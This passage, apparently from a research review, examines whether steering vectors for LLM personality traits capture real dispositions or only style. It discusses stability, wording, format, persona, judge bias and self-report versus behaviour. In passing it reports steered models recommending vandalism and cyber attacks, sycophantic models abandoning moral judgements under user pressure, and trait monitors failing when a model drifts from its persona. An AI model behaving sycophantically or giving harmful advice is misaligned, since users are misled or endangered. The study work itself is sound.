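Psychologists use this formula, called the Spearman–Brown formula, to predict how much more reliable a questionnaire becomes when they lengthen it. With $\rho = 0.915$ and $n = 15$, it gives 0.994, which matches what the researchers found for Qwen at temperature 1. Averaging removes the noise, as expected, but the fixed vector that remains includes everything that recurs from run to run, whether or not it relates to the role.

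The stability of a direction also depends on how many replies are averaged. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted difference-in-means vectors from multiple-choice data with Llama-2-7B-Chat. With 5 to 30 training examples, vectors for the same behaviour and prompt type varied enough to hide any difference between prompt types. With 200 to 500 examples, the cosine similarities between these vectors exceeded 0.99.

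A role's direction should also differ from those of similar roles. The corporate lawyer and the law professor share a field but not a professional stance, while the two professors have the same stance in different specialities. The averaged directions are quite different within both pairs, though less so on Llama.

### Rewording the prompts

*PERSONA* ran the simplest version of this test by varying the language model that writes the contrasting prompts. On the personality benchmark, steering scored 9.60 on average with the strongest of the four writer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 8.93 with the weakest, a Qwen2.5 model of about a billion parameters. A simple prompt without steering scored 8.39. But these scores measure only the vectors' effects, and vectors that point in quite different directions could still score alike.

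Braun and colleagues built vectors from 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality and attitudes, using seven types of prompt. The types differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer, whether it included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. Vectors from all seven types moved the model in the intended direction on average, and no type was clearly best. But vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

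Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, continues this work and finds that a behaviour that steers well with one type of prompt tends to steer well with the others. This suggests that how easy a behaviour is to steer depends mostly on the behaviour rather than the prompts.

Braun and colleagues' results fit two explanations. The vectors may share a small component that produces most of their effect, or they may have little in common and produce the same behaviour in different ways. If two vectors share a component that makes up the same fraction of each one's squared length, and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine equals that fraction. A cosine of 0.07 would then mean a shared component of only 7 per cent. That may be enough, since in Gao and colleagues' experiment with option letters, 15 per cent of a vector's squared length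 produced nearly all of its effect.

The lowest cosines probably overstate the effect of wording, because the prompt types also differed in where the researchers read the activations. They read them at the answer token if the prompt contained the answer, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. These positions carry different information regardless of the behaviour. The standard recipe for trait directions averages activations over a whole free-text reply, which should make it less sensitive to such details.

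Braun and colleagues also describe a check that needs no second set of prompts. For each training pair, they measured how closely its activation difference aligned with the average across all pairs. Where the differences agreed, steering was stronger and less often had the opposite of the intended effect. This reversal occurred on about a third of test items overall, and on 3 to 50 per cent in individual datasets. Low agreement is therefore a sign that no single direction fits the behaviour, though high agreement can also come from a surface feature that all the pairs share.

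### Changing the question domain

If the lawyer's direction mainly reflected legal vocabulary, it should change when the lawyer answers questions from the cashier's or the athlete's field. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested this by comparing the two halves that are averaged to make each direction, one from questions inside the role's field and one from questions outside it. On Qwen, the two halves had an average cosine of 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. The direction stays fairly similar when the subject changes, but a cosine of 0.79 is an angle of about 38 degrees, so subject matter still has some effect.

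Llama's results show why the baseline matters. Its cosine of 0.77 for the same role looks just as good, but its cosine between different roles was 0.55. That margin was too small for the cashier role, where only 10 per cent of the outside-field directions at temperature 0.5 were closest to the cashier's inside-field average. When the researchers subtracted the average of all six role directions from each one and repeated the comparison, every direction matched its own role, including the cashier's. A large component common to all the roles had been hiding the part specific to the cashier.

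For a trait such as malice, the equivalent test would compare a direction extracted from questions about personal relationships with one from questions about, say, accounting. A low cosine similarity would be hard to interpret by itself. The first direction might contain the vocabulary of relationships, or malice towards a friend and malice in accounting might be different enough for the model to represent them separately.

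### Stable directions that do not steer

Llama's role directions do nearly as well on these tests as Qwen's, but they hardly affect what Llama writes (see the last row of the table). Steering had a measurable effect on Llama only at temperature 0. On Qwen, steering clearly worked better than adding a random vector of the same size.

The researchers checked their set-up for mistakes. None of the 103 combinations of layer and strength they tried on Llama raised the average role rating above the unsteered model's, while 37 of 70 did on Qwen. They also built a vector in the same way from the instruction to answer in French. With it, up to 77 per cent of Qwen's answers were in clean, coherent French, but none of Llama's were at any strength, because steering that changed Llama's language also made its answers incoherent. The failure on Llama therefore isn't due to the roles or to the code, which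 worked on Qwen.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they point out that Chen and colleagues had steered the same Llama model successfully with opposed prompts, so contrasting a role with the model's default may be part of the problem.

Even with Qwen's directions, steering could not replace a prompt telling the model its role. On questions from the role's field, steering alone scored 24 points lower than the role prompt at temperature 1, and it did not reliably make the role last longer in 30-turn conversations.

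### Changing the answer format

A trait should give the same direction whether the model shows it in an essay or in a multiple-choice answer. Work on simpler concepts suggests this test is hard to pass. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonym and synonym, in four models. They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

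They built two kinds of vector for each relation, both by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads. For a function vector, they chose the heads whose activations, when copied into a scrambled prompt, most raised the probability of the right answer. For a concept vector, they chose the heads whose outputs were most alike across prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. The two methods chose almost entirely different heads, with at most four in common between the top 20 of each kind in any model.

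The function vectors mixed the relation with the format. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. Within a format, function vectors for different relations were almost identical in Llama 3.1 70B, with an average cosine of 0.90. Concept vectors depended much less on format, but still somewhat, with an average cosine of 0.55 within a format.

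The format of the questions used to extract a function vector can change how it steers the model. For example, Opiełka and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". The antonym function vector from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French questions instead raised the first syllables of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice questions mainly raised an opening bracket, as if to start a list of options. Concept vectors from the same three formats raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points. Overall, however, concept vectors steered less strongly than function vectors when the prompt had the same format as the questions the vectors came from.

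These are relations between words, not dispositions, so the numbers don't carry over to trait directions. But the result suggests one way a trait direction could fail when the format changes. The model may represent the trait independently of format, while the components that most influence its output tie the trait to one format. If so, researchers who choose the layer where steering works best could be unintentionally selecting for format dependence.

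The evidence for one trait, evil, is more direct and fairly encouraging. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, researchers extracted directions for "evil" from three forms of text: descriptions of what a character would do, dialogues and short narratives. They then used each direction to steer the base model OLMo-3-7B in all three forms. The judge's score for evil rose by a statistically significant amount in eight of the nine combinations. The direction from narratives had its largest effect in dialogue, where it added 25.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 5.8 in narratives. A direction that captured only the conventions of storytelling would not do this. But villainous-sounding language can appear in all three forms, so the test doesn't rule out that the directions capture this style.

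### Changing the persona

Most published trait directions come from a model in its default role of helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that directions extracted for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially depending on which persona the model was prompted to adopt. This pattern was consistent across traits and personas. Steering effects and probe performance also differed where the directions did.

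This is a serious problem for monitoring, because a direction extracted from the default assistant may be least reliable when the model has left its usual persona, which is when an operator most wants a warning. Llama 3.3 70B left its usual persona while talking with a distressed user in Lu and colleagues' study.

It is less clear whether the finding favors character or style. Each persona has its own way of speaking, so a direction for assertiveness extracted from a pirate would contrast blustering pirate talk with timid pirate talk, whose surface features differ from those of an assistant's speech. But the trait itself may also take a different form in each persona. For example, an assertive nurse insists on rechecking a dose, while an assertive negotiator holds out for a lower price. Having every persona answer in the same plain prose could help separate these explanations. If the directions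 still differed, style would be an unlikely reason.

### Why different directions can steer alike

Braun and colleagues' vectors often had little in common and yet steered about equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a mathematical reason why this can happen. A model turns its activations into logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. For a small push along $v$, the logits $o$ change roughly in proportion:

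$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $J$, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how strongly each logit responds to a small change in each activation. Suppose some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $J v_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv \quad \text{for every number } \beta$$

and all the vectors $v + \beta v_0$ steer the model identically. The set of such $v_0$ is the null space of $J$. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many directions produce the same behaviour, and behaviour alone cannot identify one of them as the trait.

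Suppose that, in the three-feature example from earlier, the later layers did not use the third feature. The vectors $(1, 2, 5)$ and $(1, 2, -3)$ would then steer the model identically, although their cosine is −0.49. As monitors, they would give scores of opposite sign on any text with a lot of the third feature, because a projection score counts every feature, whether or not the later layers use it. Non-identifiability therefore matters less for steering than for monitoring.

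The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly with the activations, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different amounts of the trait, and that at least some directions affect the output. It also relies on the linear approximation, which is safe only for small pushes. These conditions are mild, but it is less certain that $J$ has a nonzero null space. A model has far more possible tokens than activation dimensions, so every direction could affect the output. The paper relies on evidence that many directions have very small effects, which is weaker than evidence that they have none. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so a truly invisible $v_0$ would have to leave the output unchanged on all of them.

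The experiments covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and automatic classifiers scored the text. In one test, the researchers compared steering with $v$ against steering with $v$ plus a random vector perpendicular to it. They measured the difference in trait scores with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. $d$ averaged 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. In another test, they compared the difference in means with the first principal component, the axis along which the activations vary most. The cosine between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet $d$ stayed below 0.27.

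The classifier scores thus hardly changed, but the model's output did. When the researchers added a perpendicular vector as long as $v$, Qwen's next-token logits moved 85 to 105 per cent as much as they had under steering with $v$ alone, and Llama's moved 54 to 84 per cent as much. The researchers argue that this is still less than the change from replacing $v$ with a random vector, with a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 on Qwen. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector of the same length is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from $v$ as the perturbed vector is, so one would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the perpendicular directions were not special. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are somewhat better evidence that they are.

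The researchers estimated the null space from the directions in which activations rarely vary, but a push in such a direction can still change the output. When they repeated the perturbation test with several kinds of prompt, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores for those traits, but a wider spread of scores would by itself make $d$ smaller.

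So the experiments show that different vectors can produce similar trait scores, but they don't show that the model's outputs are indistinguishable. The weaker result is enough for judging a trait direction, because researchers usually validate a direction by the trait score it produces.

In an independent example, the pretraining study extracted directions for four traits from successive versions of OLMo-3-7B during training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees, but they could still steer the fully trained assistant. Later directions generally steered it more strongly. The pattern was broadly the same in a second model, Apertus-8B.

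This is some evidence that trait directions are more than a product of the extraction prompts, since something in them survives trillions of tokens of further training. But part of what survives could be tone. The directions for "evil" and "impolite" moved in parallel during pretraining, and the paper suggests the model's representations of the two may be intertwined.

### Stable confounds and failed transfers

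A direction can be highly repeatable without being valid, because repeating the extraction, like collecting more responses, does not remove a systematic difference between the groups. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from the same prompt type agreed with each other at above 0.99, while vectors from different types agreed at 0.86 at best. Whatever was specific to a prompt type therefore repeated almost perfectly.

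The role study has several possible confounds of this kind, which its researchers looked for. The largest is the component common to all six roles, which made up 36 to 76 per cent of each direction's squared length on Qwen and 65 to 84 per cent on Llama. It was stable across temperatures, with a cosine of at least 0.97. On Qwen, steering with this component alone raised the share of answers in role by 4.4 points, compared with 16.9 for the part specific to each role. It is unknown what the component represents. It was only weakly related to answer length, and it may reflect a general shift that comes with playing any role.

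A smaller confound is that 20 to 28 per cent of the Llama answers used to build the directions named the role, with phrases such as "As your M&A lawyer". Rebuilding the directions without those answers left most of them nearly unchanged, with a lowest cosine of 0.945, and moved the corporate lawyer and law professor directions up to 3.6 degrees further apart. Another possible confound is that Qwen's default prompt has a line identifying the model as Qwen, which the role prompts leave out. Each role direction may therefore partly encode the line's absence, and repetition would not reveal this.

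A direction's failure to transfer to a new task is not evidence that it captures only style, because style directions can also fail to transfer. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, vectors extracted from examples of a writing preference can lose much of their effect when researchers apply them to summaries and emails.

A direction can also fail to transfer even though it captures the right concept. Opiełka and colleagues' French function vector did not make the English word "sweet" more likely, but it did make French words with the same meaning more likely. The vector had encoded the language as well as the antonym relation. On a model like Llama, whose role directions barely worked even on familiar questions, failure on a new task may only mean that steering is weak. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect on the original task first, then report how much of it remains on the new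 one.

The most informative comparison is with a direction that everyone agrees is stylistic. Someone testing a malice direction could also extract a direction for harsh tone and test both under the same changes of wording, subject, format and persona. If both lose half their effect in a new format, the loss doesn't help determine whether the malice direction captures malice. If the malice direction still works in a format where the tone direction does nothing, such as terse numerical answers with hardly any tone to change, that is evidence that it contains something besides tone.

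## Scoring the trait without rewarding style

Most of the steering results so far rely on trait scores from an LLM judge that sees only the text. One question Zeng and colleagues used for "evil" is what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Suppose the steered model chuckles darkly, mocks honest people and then advises returning the wallet. A judge could reasonably score this reply high for its manner or low for its advice, and we couldn't tell from the score alone which one the judge had rated.

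### How a judge comes to credit style

As a simplification, suppose the judge's score for a reply is

$$J = T + \lambda S$$

where $T$ is how strongly the reply shows the disposition, $S$ is how strongly it shows the trait's usual style, and $\lambda$ is how much credit the judge gives for style. Steering then changes the score by $\Delta T + \lambda\,\Delta S$. To take invented numbers, if steering raises the disposition by 5 points and the style by 60, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the judge's score rises by 35. Most studies would count that as a success, although 30 of the 35 points come from style.

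The problem is worse when the contrast prompts and the rubric are based on the same description, as in the standard recipe, because any words about manner in that description tend to increase both $\Delta S$ and $\lambda$. Zeng and colleagues' description of assertiveness, for example, includes "minimal hedging". Their code has one file per trait, which holds the questions, the positive and negative instructions and the judge's prompt. The rubric and the instructions don't necessarily share wording, but a rubric written by someone who had never seen the contrast prompts would be a more independent test.

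Changing the judge model doesn't solve the problem either. Karny and colleagues used a judge from a different company than the model that wrote their prompts, which guards against a model favouring its own work. But two models from different companies can both have learned to associate chuckling with villains.

### Varying personality and style separately

Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, measured how much style can affect such scores. They had GPT-5.2 play an agent in ten-turn conversations with another LLM agent, and varied three parts of its prompt independently:

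- **Personality:** no instruction, or a list of adjectives for a high level of one of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).
- **Role:** a chat partner, or a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop.
- **Style:** no instruction, or one sentence asking the agent to make its expressions as emotional, or as rational, as possible.

This gives 54 combinations. Each was used for 20 conversations in English and 20 in Japanese, making 1,080 in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the agent on each trait from 1 to 5.

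The table shows results for English conversations in the chat-partner role. The figures are $\omega^2$ values, which estimate the share of variation in the scores that a factor accounts for. For each trait, the analysis combines conversations with that trait's instruction and conversations with no personality instruction.

| Judged trait | Share due to trait instruction | Share due to style instruction |
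|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.730 | 0.055 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.065 | 0.638 |
| Extraversion | 0.329 | 0.197 |
| Agreeableness | 0.095 | 0.454 |
| Neuroticism | 0.731 | 0.072 |

For conscientiousness, one sentence about style accounted for about ten times as much variation as an instruction to be organised, reliable and thorough. This may be partly because GPT-5.2 seems conscientious by default, so the trait instruction can add little.

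When the prompt specified no trait at all, style still changed the scores. The emotional style raised agreeableness and neuroticism and lowered conscientiousness. The rational style raised conscientiousness and lowered extraversion and openness. Nagao and colleagues don't give separate effect sizes for these conversations, but one can work out the figure for neuroticism from their results. Every conversation with the neuroticism instruction received the maximum score, so all the variation due to style came from the 60 conversations without it. The published $F$ statistic of 35.34 turns out to be the same for those 60 alone, which gives

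$$\omega^2 = \frac{2\,(35.34 - 1)}{2\,(35.34 - 1) + 60} \approx 0.53$$

Style accounted for about half of the variation in judged neuroticism when the prompt specified no trait, compared with 7 per cent in the combined analysis.

The judge's instructions probably contributed to these effects, since they named "tone, word choice, interaction style" as the primary source of evidence. That was reasonable for this study, which was meant to measure the impression an agent gives rather than its "true" personality. But it would be a mistake to use the same score as evidence of a disposition.

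However, the style instructions changed what the agents talked about and did, as well as their tone. In one sample conversation, the agent with the emotional instruction says it has felt lonely for weeks and that at night it thinks no one would notice if it disappeared. In another, the agent with the rational instruction ranks a colleague's tasks by deadline and impact and adds two checkpoints to the schedule. Neither agent's instructions mentioned loneliness or planning. A judge that ignored tone might still have rated the first agent as more neurotic and the second as more conscientious. The experiment therefore shows that asking for a style changes trait scores, but not how much of the change is due to tone alone.

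Among agents told to be conscientious, the emotional style lowered the conscientiousness score in casual chat but not when the agent was buying or selling something. This may be because buying or selling gave the judge some conduct to rate, so it relied less on tone.

Nagao and colleagues also had a second model, o3-mini, rate the English conversations. The correlation between its scores and Gemini's ranged from 0.50 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism. They treat this only as evidence that LLM judges agree with each other, because two judges can respond to style in the same way. The study prompted its agents rather than steering them, but a trait direction that made replies more emotional would probably shift a similar judge's scores too.

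### What steering does to the text

The audit of 53 traits by Zeng and colleagues shows which traits a judge detects most easily in steered text. The traits came from four areas: therapy-like conversations, general personality and style, primary-school teaching, and work as an autonomous agent. They measured how much the judge's score for each trait rose between no steering and the strongest steering, averaged over several layers. In Qwen3-8B, the largest gains were for hyperbolic (42 points), impolite (41), rigidly following a protocol (39), hallucinating (39) and over-identifying with a patient (37). In gpt-oss-20b, they were for hyperbolic (46), playful (40), excessive validation (35), sycophantic (33) and over-interpreting (30). Scores for all nine agentic traits, such as being resourceful or ethical, hardly moved, with average gains of 4 points in Qwen3-8B and 2 in gpt-oss-20b.

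Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering favours exaggerated and undesirable styles. They suggest that expressive teaching traits respond well to steering because these traits visibly change the writing, such as by adding imaginative examples and energetic language.

Part of the pattern comes from the scale's 100-point ceiling, though. A trait that already scores 90 without steering can gain at most 10 points, and well-trained assistants score high on desirable traits from the start. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b gained 10.3 points, but it started at 76, so it covered 43 per cent of the distance to 100. If hyperbole had started from zero, its 45.5-point gain would have covered 46 per cent. Measured this way, the two traits may be much closer than they are in the ranking.

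The audit also didn't test random directions as a control. If pushing a model hard in any direction makes its writing erratic, a judge might score some of that as exaggeration. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models under test. Its scores for a third model's replies followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits, which is some reassurance.

One result doesn't fit the idea that the judge merely rewards a harsh tone. Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with two trait directions at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. If the directions for "evil" and "sarcastic" mainly added the same harsh tone, and the judge credited that tone under both names, combining them should have kept both scores high. Instead, both scores fell by more than 20 points, as they did when "angry" was combined with "evil". This is only weak evidence that the traits are separate,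 because adding two vectors at full strength may simply have damaged the text.

### High trait scores on poor answers

Damage to the text was easy to see in a study of 50 behaviours. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, public figures, and formatting habits. GPT-4.1 rated the replies for the trait, using a separate rubric for each behaviour, and also for coherence and relevance to the question. The average trait scores varied a lot by category:

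| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak take this to mean that steering changes dispositions well but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. This is the most favourable reading for trait directions, and the gap between categories is large. But under steering, coherence averaged only 49 and relevance 44, compared with about 88 and about 80 under prompting. These averages cover all the categories, so they don't show how coherent the personality replies were. Even so, they show that a trait score needs a quality score beside it, because a reply that ignores the question and talks enthusiastically about friendship could score very well for extraversion.

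The study's results are also inconsistent. In a separate experiment that varied steering strength, personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower than stock characters and formatting habits, nearly the reverse of the order in the table. Bas and Novak warn that their judge may have confused how easy a trait is to detect with how well steering worked, and so favoured "exaggerated, caricature-like outputs over subtle, realistic ones".

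This bears on the null result mentioned earlier, that greater separation between the positive and negative examples doesn't predict better steering. The correlation was −0.045, but with only 50 behaviours the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the result rules out a strong relation but not a modest one. It is also unclear what Bas and Novak correlated, since they describe separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in judged trait scores in another. If they used judged scores, the null result means that a larger score gap between the examples does not predict a better steering vector.

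### Theatrical speech away from the Assistant

Strong steering can also produce an unrequested dramatic style. Lu and colleagues gave three models roles close to their usual one, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked introspective questions such as "Who are you?" while steering them away from their default persona along the Assistant Axis. Slight steering made the models more likely to take on the role completely. When asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B in the role of an economist normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. At extreme strengths, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

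In Qwen, the directions for "dramatic", "enigmatic" and "subversive" are among those that point most strongly away from the Assistant, although nothing in the construction of the axis singles out theatrical characters. Steering strongly toward any trait that the Assistant lacks might therefore also make the output somewhat dramatic, and a judge might take the drama as a sign of the trait. One could test this by steering away from the Assistant without using the trait direction. If the judge's score for "evil" rises almost as much as it does with the trait direction, little of the effect is specific to that direction.

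Lu and colleagues' results show that drama and harm can vary separately. "Angel" and "demon" lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Steering also changed the substance of the model's advice. Llama recommended vandalism and cyber attacks when prompted to play an extremist environmentalist, but when it was also steered towards the Assistant, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. A judge should be able to recognise that difference even if both answers were written in plain prose.

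### Prompts written to graded levels

Style can confound a projection score just as it can confound a judge's score. Karny and colleagues' check against system prompts written to graded trait levels, described earlier, doesn't rule this out, because a direction that captured only style could have passed it.

To see why, let $L$ be the requested level. A prompt for a higher level of empathy will ask for more concern for the user and also for warmer language, so suppose that the trait content is $bL$ and the style content is $cL$. If the direction gives weight $w_T$ to the trait and $w_S$ to style, the projection score is

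$$s = (w_T b + w_S c)\,L + \text{noise}$$

The regression estimates only the sum in brackets. If $w_T$ is zero, the score still rises linearly with the level, and $R^2$ can be just as high. Separating trait from style would require varying them independently, for example by requesting prompts for a very caring assistant that uses clipped, formal language. Nagao and colleagues' experiment took this approach, but applying it to projection scores is a proposal.

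Two other details weaken the check. A version of Claude Haiku wrote both the contrast prompts and the graded prompts, so the two sets may share habits of phrasing. Karny and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest average $R^2$ on the graded prompts, which makes the reported figures somewhat optimistic.

The check is reasonable evidence that the scores track how strongly a prompt asks for a trait. The researchers extracted the directions from replies, but the directions also worked on instructions, which are a different kind of text, and they responded to the degree of a trait as well as its presence. Length is unlikely to explain the result, because every graded prompt was supposed to have three sentences, although Karny and colleagues found elsewhere that shorter prompts gave larger scores for the same content. The check can also fail, as the weak result for hallucination shows.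 However, Karny and colleagues took the scores at the end of the system prompt, before the model had replied, so the check doesn't measure how the chatbot behaves.

### Scoring procedures that help

The simplest improvement is to score every reply on more than one rubric. *PERSONA* did this for rival traits when it measured how much steering towards "nervous" also raised the score for "careless". Rubrics for style could be added too, covering theatricality, harshness or emotional tone. This is still a proposal, but Lu and colleagues took a step towards it by having a judge classify each reply as coming from the Assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character or a mystical speaker. Esoteric prose therefore had its own category and did not count as evidence of a human role.

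Style rubrics let us compare a trait direction with a style direction at the same level of style. In the invented example at the start of this section, the trait direction raised style by 60 points and the judged trait score by 35. If a direction for theatrical speech raises the trait score by 30 at a strength that also raises style by 60, the remaining 5 points are the best estimate of $\Delta T$. This assumes that the judge credits both kinds of theatricality equally and that the style direction does not change the disposition, so the comparison is worth repeating with several styles.

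A judge that knows the target trait may also find it because it is looking for it. A blind judge would see only the reply and a list of possible traits and styles, and choose the one that fits best. With ten options, guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Blind judging is a proposal for trait directions, and its value depends on the list. A judge choosing from "evil", "cheerful" and "shy" will pick "evil" for any sinister voice. The choice is more informative if the list also includes "theatrical but harmless" and "angry".

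The judge can also work without a list. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, using vectors for medical and unsafe content. For each of 128 general instructions, they gave GPT-5.4-nano the model's normal reply and its replies at three steering strengths, and asked it to name the most prominent new concept. They then measured how similar the 128 answers were in meaning by taking the average cosine between their text embeddings.

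For the medical vector at a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity was only 0.205. The judge named concepts as different as immune signalling, scientific studies and, in one case, increased fuel consumption in heavy traffic. The "unsafe" vector at an earlier layer scored higher, at 0.504, because its concept was mostly cyberattacks. An ordinary rubric for unsafe content could have scored those replies highly without showing how narrow the vector was.

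Hiramatsu and colleagues also split the vectors into components and had a judge interpret each one. The judge described one component of the medical vector in Llama 3.1 8B as "Frequent use of the word 'patients'", a kind of vocabulary effect that a trait rubric tends to miss.

Open-ended naming could be extended to character traits. If the judge mostly answered "dark humour" and "dramatic narration" for an "evil" direction, this would be a strong sign that the direction captures style. But asking for the most prominent change favours whatever is easiest to notice, so a striking change in style could mask a real change in the advice. Asking separately about changes in the wording and in the recommendations would help with this. Another weakness is that similar answers show only that a direction is consistent, and a pure style direction can be consistent too.

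Zeng and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues validated GPT-4.1-mini's trait scores against human ratings. Lu and colleagues found 91.6 per cent agreement between their LLM judge and a human on 200 replies, but both were rating harmfulness, which is easier to define than most traits. A judge that agrees with human raters may still reward style, because people also infer character from tone. Human ratings would be more useful if some raters scored the style alone and others scored a plain summary of what the reply recommends.

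A further step, proposed here, is neutral rewriting. A second model rewrites each reply, steered and unsteered, in the same plain register, keeping every claim, recommendation and decision. The judge then scores only the rewritten versions. If steering raises the trait score by 35 points on the original replies but by only 5 on the rewritten ones, most of the effect was in the style. In Nagao and colleagues' conversations, rewriting would remove the emotional agent's tone but keep its account of weeks of loneliness.

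A rewriting model with safety training may soften harmful advice while it removes the menace, which would make a genuine malice direction look stylistic. Researchers can check for this by including replies they wrote themselves. Replies that give harmful advice in plain language should keep their scores after rewriting, while theatrical but harmless replies should lose theirs. Rewriting suits traits such as malice, dishonesty and risk-taking, but not warmth or humour, because removing the style would remove part of the trait.

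## Testing the direction on what the model says and what it does

Neutral rewriting removes the tone from a reply, but the judge still scores text. A behavioural task scores only the model's choice, such as how many cards it would turn over in a gambling game. The answer is a number, so it has no reckless or timid tone. Researchers can then compare the choice with the model's self-report, usually its answers to a questionnaire about itself. Steering with a direction that captures a disposition to take risks should change both, while steering with one that captures only how risk-takers describe themselves should change the questionnaire answers but not the number of cards.

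### What models say and do without steering

Self-report and behaviour often disagree even in unsteered models. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on self-control to 12 instruction-tuned models, from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology experiments, with scores that don't depend on tone. In the Columbia Card Task, the player decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that some carry a penalty. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model a moral dilemma, then repeated it with a contrary opinion from the user and recorded whether the model changed its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyped word associations and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

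Han and colleagues ran each model under several system prompts and temperatures and tested whether its questionnaire scores predicted its behaviour. About 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Only one model, Qwen3-235B, matched the human directions reliably more often than chance, at 82 per cent.

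If self-report and behaviour were unrelated, about 5 per cent of the associations should have been significant. So the two were probably related to some extent, but not in the ways that the trait names suggest. One weakness of the comparison is that a correlation needs variation, and each model varied only with its prompt and random sampling. A model with a very firm disposition would hardly vary, so its questionnaire scores might not predict its behaviour.

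A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the model's persona, using three styles of prompt to tell models to be agreeable or to have strong self-control. Self-reported agreeableness and self-control rose sharply, as intended. But the agreeable persona had only weak and inconsistent effects on sycophancy, and the self-controlled persona made no significant difference to the number of cards. Sycophancy is arguably a loose test of agreeableness, since an agreeable person need not give up a moral judgement when someone disagrees. The card result is harder to explain this way, because people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks.

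The study also shows that consistent self-description is not evidence of consistent behaviour. Instruction tuning made the models' self-reports 40 to 45 per cent less variable, but the tuned models' self-reports predicted their behaviour poorly.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched self-report and behaviour much more closely. They took 260 statements from established questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote 155 of them as statements about giving advice, such as recommending that people think about the future. A language model then wrote 16 short scenarios from each statement, in which a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. In one scenario, the user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked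 their savings or work schedule. The researchers kept a scenario only if three annotators all agreed that it tested its statement, which left 2,262. For each scenario, ten other people then chose the action they preferred.

The researchers tested 25 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every scenario 20 times, in no more than two sentences, and had to recommend one of two actions. An LLM judge then identified the recommended action. An excited answer and a dry one count the same if they give the same advice, so the outcome measures the model's choice rather than its wording. However, the model is choosing for someone else and doesn't bear the consequences.

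Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the models' self-reports with their recommendations only on scenarios where fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed, because a model might follow a clear social norm whatever its own tendency. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half of the time. This contrast is less damaging to the self-reports than it looks, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to recommending the impulsive action in half of a set of dilemmas, especially when the researchers selected dilemmas that divide people.

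Their other two comparisons don't depend on matching the scales. Self-reports often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement was not consistently associated with acting on it more, and for several traits it was associated with acting on it less. The researchers plot these results without reporting correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how strong any remaining relation is.

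### When self-reports do predict behaviour

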